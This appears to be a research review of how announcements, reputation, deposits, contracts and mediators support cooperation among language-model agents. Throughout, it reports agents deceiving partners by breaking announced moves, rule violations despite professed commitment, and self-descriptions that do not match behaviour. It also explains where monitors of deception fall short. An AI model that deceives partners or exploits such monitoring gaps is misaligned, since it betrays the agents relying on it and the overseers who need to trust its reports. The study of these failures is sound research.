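The private reasoning apparently didn't help separate the groups, while the activations separated them perfectly. However, the researchers recorded the activations as the agent stated its action. It would be surprising if the choice weren't detectable then, and a monitor with such access could just read the action. The agent also wrote its message only after choosing, so the result doesn't show that a monitor could detect a plan to deceive before the agent made a promise. To protect a receiver, the method would have to work before the receiver acts.

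The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one 12-billion-parameter model whose instructions invited it to deceive, and the smaller group had only 25 cases. The test of the private reasoning counted only single words and word pairs, so a careful reader might notice more. The result's uncertainty range is 0.36 to 0.65, so the reasoning could still contain a weak signal.

Even a reliable AUC wouldn't show how often a monitor's alarms are right, because AUC doesn't depend on how common the behavior is. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated classifier in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024). At one setting, 87% of its alarms were correct when 10% of cases were positive, but only 39% were correct when 1% of cases were positive. A monitor looking for rare broken promises would have the same problem, and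 would again need the probability of a broken promise after the signal.

### Asking an agent whether it will comply

Asking an agent how it intends to behave would be much easier. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tried this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), with three open-weight models acting as assistants in 12 regulated fields. They first asked each assistant how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a case to decide and challenged its decision. Another model rated how strongly the assistant had committed itself to the rules, from 1 to 5.

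All three models scored 4 or 5 in every run. But with the standard instructions, GLM-5.3-Flash broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma 4 31B in 2.9%.

Every assistant professed a strong commitment to following the rules, so this rating could not distinguish the runs that would end in a violation from the rest. The assistants complied more than 93% of the time, which would be enough to trust them even at a threshold of 7/8, but an operator could learn this rate only by observing what they did. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question might have produced more varied answers. A general commitment is also vaguer than an announcement of a particular move.

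Other work suggests that models don't describe their own behavior well. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared models' answers to personality questions with their behavior in records of real tasks, and found an average correlation of only 0.11. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models 23 questions, ten times each, about how they typically behave. Their answers did not reliably identify what they most often did.

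### Messages that predict actions but influence nobody

An agent's messages can closely match its actions even when all other agents ignore them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced two terms for this distinction. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages are related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if messages from others change its behavior.

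Researchers trained pairs of small neural networks by trial and error on games whose payoffs changed every round. The networks could exchange symbols that had no meaning at the start. One network in a pair learned to signal its next action clearly, and the mutual information between messages and actions was well above what random messages would give, so the networks appeared to have learned to communicate.

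The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The mutual information between an agent's original message and its action hardly changed, falling from 0.202 to 0.198 in the smallest games. The original messages could not have influenced the other agent, so something else must have made them correlate with the sender's actions. Each agent used the same internal layers to produce its message and its action. When the researchers gave it separate layers for each, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

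In the original setup, changing a message had almost no effect on the other network's choice in 89% of the smallest games, and in an even higher percentage of the larger ones. The messages were also redundant, because an observer could predict a network's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

A monitor may still find such messages useful for prediction, but shouldn't take them as evidence that the agents are coordinating. The reverse happened with Charness's senders, whose announcements revealed little about their intent but greatly increased stag hunting. A monitor can measure signaling from logs of messages and actions, but the surest way to test for listening is to change a message and see whether the receiver acts differently. Lowe and colleagues recommend using several measures, including one of this kind.

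Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, as in the tests with unrelated text in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied agents that solve problems together by passing each other internal representations instead of text. They replaced some messages with ones the sender had produced for a different problem.

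In one test on math problems, messages about the right problem lowered the receiver's accuracy by 1 percentage point, while messages about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points. The 5.2-point difference shows that the receiver used the content, but this benefit was slightly smaller than the harm from receiving any message at all. A larger model showed the opposite pattern, so one model's result can't be assumed to hold for another.

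Buscemi and colleagues found signs that agents in their games responded to each other's numerical messages. In single games, agents' choices depended on the numbers their partners generated, but not on random numbers presented in the same way. The messages' effect on cooperation varied by model. The researchers therefore advise anyone monitoring such a channel to look for patterns in the messages themselves. All four models favored a small set of numbers, often taken from the payoffs.

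A pattern in the numbers can show that they aren't random, but it doesn't predict an agent's next move. As Lowe and colleagues note, an agent that always sends the same message produces a perfectly regular pattern that reveals nothing about what it will do next.

### When a record no longer applies

An accurate log can still mislead if it leaves things out. If an agent makes announcements only when it plans to hunt stag, its silence is also informative, so a monitor should count silence as a message. The log should also show what the agent had read before it acted, because most of the broken promises in Clark and colleagues' fixed-hare game came after the other player had announced hare. An agent that has kept nearly every promise to trusting partners may still break one to a wary partner.

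An agent's behavior may also change over time. The formula for mutual information treats all rounds as products of the same process, and Timme and Lapish say an experiment has to be designed to justify that assumption. In Shi and colleagues' Tragedy of the Commons game, Claude agents broke 95% of their announcements in the first round and 41% in the last, so their average of 54% is a poor guide to both the first round and what a partner should expect next. A monitor can calculate the figures separately for early and late rounds, although each calculation then uses fewer cases.

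Changes in incentives are harder to detect in advance. Suppose the first agent's partners had ignored its announcements throughout the log. False promises would have gained it nothing, so a monitor can't tell from the log how often it would lie to a partner who believed it. If the monitor then tells receivers to start trusting the agent, that may give it a reason to become less honest.

Applying a record to a different game is even riskier. The second agent's likelihood ratio of 17 was high enough because it hunted stag half the time. If it were just as honest in a game where it hunted stag only 20% of the time, the probability of stag after a stag announcement would fall from 94% to 81%.

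Honesty in one game may not carry over to another either, since the likelihood ratio depends on what a liar stands to gain. In Charness's one-way sessions, the ratio was 7.7 in the fixed-hare game and 1.0 with the Manchester payoffs. Before using an old record in a new game, a monitor should at least check whether an agent that plans to defect has more to gain from a false promise in the new game.

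Combining games in one log can create a correlation between messages and actions that doesn't exist within any single game. For example, an agent might always announce and hunt stag in a safe game, and always announce and hunt hare in a risky one. If it plays both equally often, the combined log has one bit of mutual information between message and action, and no broken promises. But the agent's message never varies within a game, so someone who already knows which game it is playing learns nothing more about its action from the message. If the agent then announced stag in the risky game, the log would have no earlier case of that announcement in that game to judge it by.

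Combining results from different games can also hide a relationship between messages and actions. Lowe and colleagues describe a sender that always tells the truth and a receiver that always chooses its best response. If the payoffs vary at random, the same message leads the receiver to choose different actions in different games. Averaged over all the games, the receiver's choices seem unrelated to the messages, even though it uses every message.

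An agent can keep its name, instructions and memory while the model behind it changes. Kang and colleagues gave three models the same description of an assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure. Compliance differed by 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, while GLM and DeepSeek were too close to tell apart. The 2.5-point difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers didn't adjust for having compared several pairs. These differences are small, but if an agent must keep at least 7/8 of its promises to be worth trusting, a two-point fall from 89% would make trusting it a mistake. An operator who replaces the model should therefore test the agent again before relying on its old record.

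## Records, contracts and other ways to back an announcement

An operator who can't rely on an agent's past record can still impose consequences when the agent doesn't do what it announced. The announcement is then no longer cheap talk, and in a stag hunt even small consequences can be enough.

In Aumann's game, a hare hunter gains at most 1 point by falsely promising to hunt stag, so an expected penalty above 1 point makes the announcement self-signaling. A strong enough dislike of lying would have the same effect, but the receiver can look up the size of a penalty. If a verifier catches only half of the lies, the penalty has to be above 2 points.

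The penalty also makes a sender that meant what it said less likely to back out when it doubts the receiver. With a penalty of 1.1 points, a sender that has announced stag should keep its word if it is at least 74% sure that the receiver will hunt stag. Without the penalty, it would need to be 87.5% sure. The penalty can be much larger without deterring honest senders. Suppose an honest haulier's bookings fail one time in ten, and it incurs the penalty each time. If its partner trusts it, it can expect 8.9 points minus a tenth of the penalty. That is more than the 7 points it would get if both hunted hare, as long as the penalty is below 19.

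### Stag hunts need less policing

Charness's experiment lets us compare a stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma in the same units. In his prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator earns 120 instead of 90, so a promise to cooperate is self-committing only if the penalty for breaking it is above 30. Even then, Aumann's problem can remain, because a player set on defecting could gain by lying. With a penalty of 40, a believed lie would earn 80, compared with 70 for mutual defection. Only a penalty above 50 removes the incentive to lie.

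| | Stag hunts | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty that makes it pay to keep a promise to a cooperator | None needed | More than 30 |
| Penalty that makes a false promise unprofitable | More than 10 | More than 50 |
| Share of false promises a verifier must catch if the penalty is 60 | More than 1 in 6 | More than 5 in 6 |

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties for both players. A receiver that is certain the sender will cooperate still does best by defecting, so a sender that committed only itself to cooperating would be left with 10 points. In the stag hunt, a receiver that believes the sender's promise does best by cooperating, even without a penalty.

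Announcements therefore need much less verification where cooperation is already an equilibrium. Occasional spot checks might be enough for two hauliers in the position Aumann described, but not for two in a prisoner's dilemma. In either case, the verifier only has to compare the announcement with the later action. That comparison doesn't show whether the sender was sincere, so a sender that meant what it announced and then changed its mind gets the same penalty as a liar.

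### Deposits

A penalty works only if someone can collect it, which may be difficult when the other party is software run by an unknown company. One solution is to collect the money in advance. Bracht and Feltovich, in *Efficiency in the trust game*, tested this with a game in which an investor could hand money to an allocator. The money grew, and the allocator then either split the proceeds or kept them all. Before the investor decided, the allocator put an amount into escrow, and lost it if he kept all the proceeds.

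When allocators chose a deposit high enough to make splitting worthwhile, the players reached efficient outcomes. Investors still invested a good deal when the high deposit was unavailable or not chosen, but much less than when allocators chose it.

To deter a lie, a deposit only has to exceed what the liar would gain, even if the victim would lose more. If each point in Aumann's table is worth $1,000, a haulier that promises to commit its trucks and then holds them back gains at most $1,000 by lying, while its partner loses $7,000 compared with holding back too. A deposit of $1,100 removes the incentive to lie, but it would not cover the partner's loss if the promise failed for some other reason.

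Before acting, the receiver can check that the deposit exists and how large it is. Whoever holds the deposit must later be able to tell whether the trucks turned up.

### Words against deeds

Even with no money at stake, a receiver may still be able to see what the sender did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared seeing a sender's last move with hearing an announcement. Students played ten rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. They had a new partner every round. In some sessions, one member of each pair announced a move. In others, the receiver instead saw the move that member had made in the previous round against someone else.

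The table shows how often players cooperated and the likelihood ratio of each cooperative signal, calculated from the published counts.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with no signal | 22% | 61% | 54% |
| Cooperation with announcements | 40% | 84% | 56% |
| Cooperation with visible past moves | 40% | 76% | 63% |
| Likelihood ratio of an announcement | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
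| Likelihood ratio of a past move | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Duffy and Feltovich conclude that words speak louder than actions in the stag hunt and that the reverse holds in the other two games. In the stag hunt, announcements matched players' next moves 89% of the time, and past moves matched them 80%. The likelihood ratios for announcements and past moves are much closer than those percentages, so announcements seem to have come true more often partly because people who could talk hunted stag more often.

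A hare hunter in this stag hunt gained nothing by lying, as in Cooper and colleagues' game, so the result doesn't show that words would also work better in Aumann's game.

Past moves were informative mainly because they reflected players' habits rather than their plans. Even in the prisoner's dilemma sessions without signals, players who had cooperated in one round cooperated again 37% of the time, compared with 16% for players who had defected.

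### Why a record should include past promises

A later experiment, *Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006), showed receivers both the sender's announcement and its previous move. On average, this led to no more cooperation than either signal alone. When the two signals agreed, they were right 96% of the time in the stag hunt and 77% in the prisoner's dilemma. When they conflicted, players in these two games did about as badly as players who had no signals.

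Some receivers also saw what the sender had announced in the previous round, which told them whether it had lied. Announcements were much less reliable when they came from senders that had lied. Among senders that had just hunted hare and now announced stag, those that had honestly announced hare went on to hunt stag in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 1 of 18 for those that had promised stag and broken the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding figures were 14 of 53 for honest senders and 7 of 93 for those that had broken a promise.

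A receiver who saw only past moves could not have told these senders apart. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a record of an agent's actions is much more useful if it also includes what the agent had said it would do. But receivers may not make good use of such a record. Duffy and Feltovich found no statistically reliable sign that the receivers they studied took past lies into account.

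Making past actions visible helped most clearly in a trust game. In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009), an investor received 2 points to keep or invest. If the investor invested, the allocator could split the proceeds, for 4 points each, or keep all 8. The 240 participants played five ordinary rounds and then ten more in one of four versions.

| What the investor learned in advance | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split |
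|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 41% |
| The allocator's announcement | 41% | 40% |
| The allocator's last choice | 63% | 82% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

Announcements made almost no difference, as expected in a game where the allocator always earns more by keeping everything. Seeing a single past choice roughly doubled the share who split. *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts*, a later experiment on trust, also found that past behavior counts for more than nonbinding pledges.

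### What a reputation is worth

The allocators behaved well because the next investor would be watching. In the last round or two, the share who split fell to about the same level as without observation. Bracht and Feltovich suggest that a few allocators prefer to split, and that selfish ones imitate them while a good reputation attracts investment. An investor can verify an allocator's record but can't tell from it whether the allocator is selfish.

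We can treat a lost reputation as a penalty and calculate how many later rounds it takes to outweigh the gain from lying. In Aumann's game, a hare hunter gains 1 point from a successful lie. If nobody believes it afterwards, it earns 7 instead of 9 in each later round, so lying leaves it worse off if it expects more than half a round to follow on average. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 30 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 20 in each later round without trust, so it must expect more than one and a half further rounds for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

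These figures assume that every later partner recognizes the agent. If only half do, the number of further rounds needed doubles. If an agent can return under a new name, and others trust newcomers as much as agents with a clean record, a broken promise has no consequences. Treating newcomers with suspicion would solve this, but it would also penalize honest newcomers. An operator can rename a software agent much more easily than a person can change identity, so a reputation system for agents needs to attach the record to something that is hard to replace, such as the company that answers for the agent.

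### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several of these mechanisms on language-model agents. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games in which selfish players do badly: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other. Every agent had instructions to maximize its own points. The models played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

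In the repetition treatment, the same two agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation treatments, partners changed every round, but agents could see what a new partner had done recently. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

For the other two mechanisms, each agent wrote a proposal and the group voted on which to use. A contract specifies payments between players that depend on their moves. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player 0. Suppose a contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5 points. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does: 2 points instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

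A mediator moves for any player that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. The plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates.

In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

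| Mechanism | Average score | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's history | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation among rational players, and the agents had enough future rounds to make a good reputation worthwhile. The low reputation scores therefore reflect how the models played rather than the incentives. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. More information led to worse results, much as conflicting signals did for Duffy and Feltovich's students.

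With a contract or mediator, an agent doesn't need to interpret its partner's character. The averages also include weaker models, such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate even when that was clearly best. A contract doesn't guarantee a fair division. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, partly because it was too generous.

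Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a baseline. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to hunt stag reliably, perhaps because they complicated a simple game. A mediator suits this kind of game better. Suppose a booking platform commits both fleets if both hauliers sign up, and neither fleet otherwise. A haulier then risks nothing by signing up, because it can't be left waiting alone, so it doesn't need to be 7/8 sure of its partner.

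Both mechanisms need an outside party that can either observe the moves and transfer the money, or make the moves itself. Bracht and Feltovich object that people often face trust problems precisely because no such authority exists, and that if one did, it could simply impose the best outcome. This objection is weaker for software agents, which may already work through a shared platform. But the platform would enforce harmful agreements just as well, so two hauliers could use the same contract to keep their prices high.

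### Programs that can read each other

Agents could also do without an outsider if each could inspect how the other makes decisions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 with a model in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

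In a prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." With Charness's payoffs, both then earn 90. A player who submits a different program faces defection and earns at most 70, so neither has a reason to switch. Unlike a promise, the program commits the player to cooperating only with someone who has made the same commitment.

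The main practical obstacle is knowing what the other program will do. Comparing the two programs' text is easy, but it fails if they differ by a single space, even when they would always behave alike. Comparing their behavior is much harder, because no general method can predict what every possible program will do, and two programs that try to simulate each other may never finish.

A language-model agent's program includes billions of numerical weights, which companies often keep secret and nobody can read like ordinary code. The receiver would also need proof that the program it inspected is the one running. It might be more realistic to put only the final step in simple code. For example, a short script that both hauliers can read could book the trucks once both have agreed. They could then verify the script without understanding the models behind each agent's decision whether to use it.

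### Keeping track of who is owed what

Every mechanism that punishes broken promises must track which promises are still in force. A haulier shouldn't lose its deposit for holding back trucks after its partner has called off the deal. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tested whether models can keep track of this in 1,440 scripted team chats. In those chats an assistant made promises to its human colleagues, but agents dealing with each other would face the same problem.

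When the recipient of a promise canceled it, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs, typically after acknowledging the cancellation. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never carried out a canceled promise, but when an uninvolved colleague told it to drop a promise, it did so in 89% of runs.

These two errors had different remedies. Adding a paragraph to the instructions on who may cancel a request raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 35% to 63%. The paragraph hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B, which needed to be reminded whether the promise was still owed. When agents kept their own ledger of promises, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out canceled ones. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 49% with the paragraph alone and 83% with both the paragraph and the ledger.

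A shared ledger could also help a verifier by showing who made each promise, to whom, and whether that party had released the agent from it. It can't show whether the agent still intends to keep an open promise.

### Repairing trust after a defection

Penalties and records discourage broken promises but won't prevent all of them, so partners also need a way to start cooperating again. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment on apologies, an agent that had supposedly defected on a cooperator had 0 penalty points and its victim had 10. The agent could offer to take over some of the victim's points. The table shows how often both agents cooperated in the next round.

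| Model | Average offer, when made | Both cooperated after an apology with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

An offer of 5 would have left both agents with the same penalty, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini came close to making full amends. But we can't conclude that the offers restored cooperation. GPT-5.5 apologized without an offer only once, so we have almost nothing to compare its offers with. Between Claude agents, mutual cooperation was more common after apologies without an offer (9 of 16) than after apologies with one.

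With Mistral, the problem was mostly that the other agent didn't respond to attempts to make amends, even sincere ones. The agent that had apologized and offered compensation cooperated in 18 of the 30 cases, but its partner cooperated in only one.

The offers also differed from a deposit, which an agent loses if it defects on its next move. They were compensation for an earlier defection, and the amount is the same whatever the agent does next, so a selfish agent that has just paid it has as much reason to defect as before. A partner can verify the payment, but to rely on the agent's next promise, it would need some of the payment held back until the agent has kept that promise.
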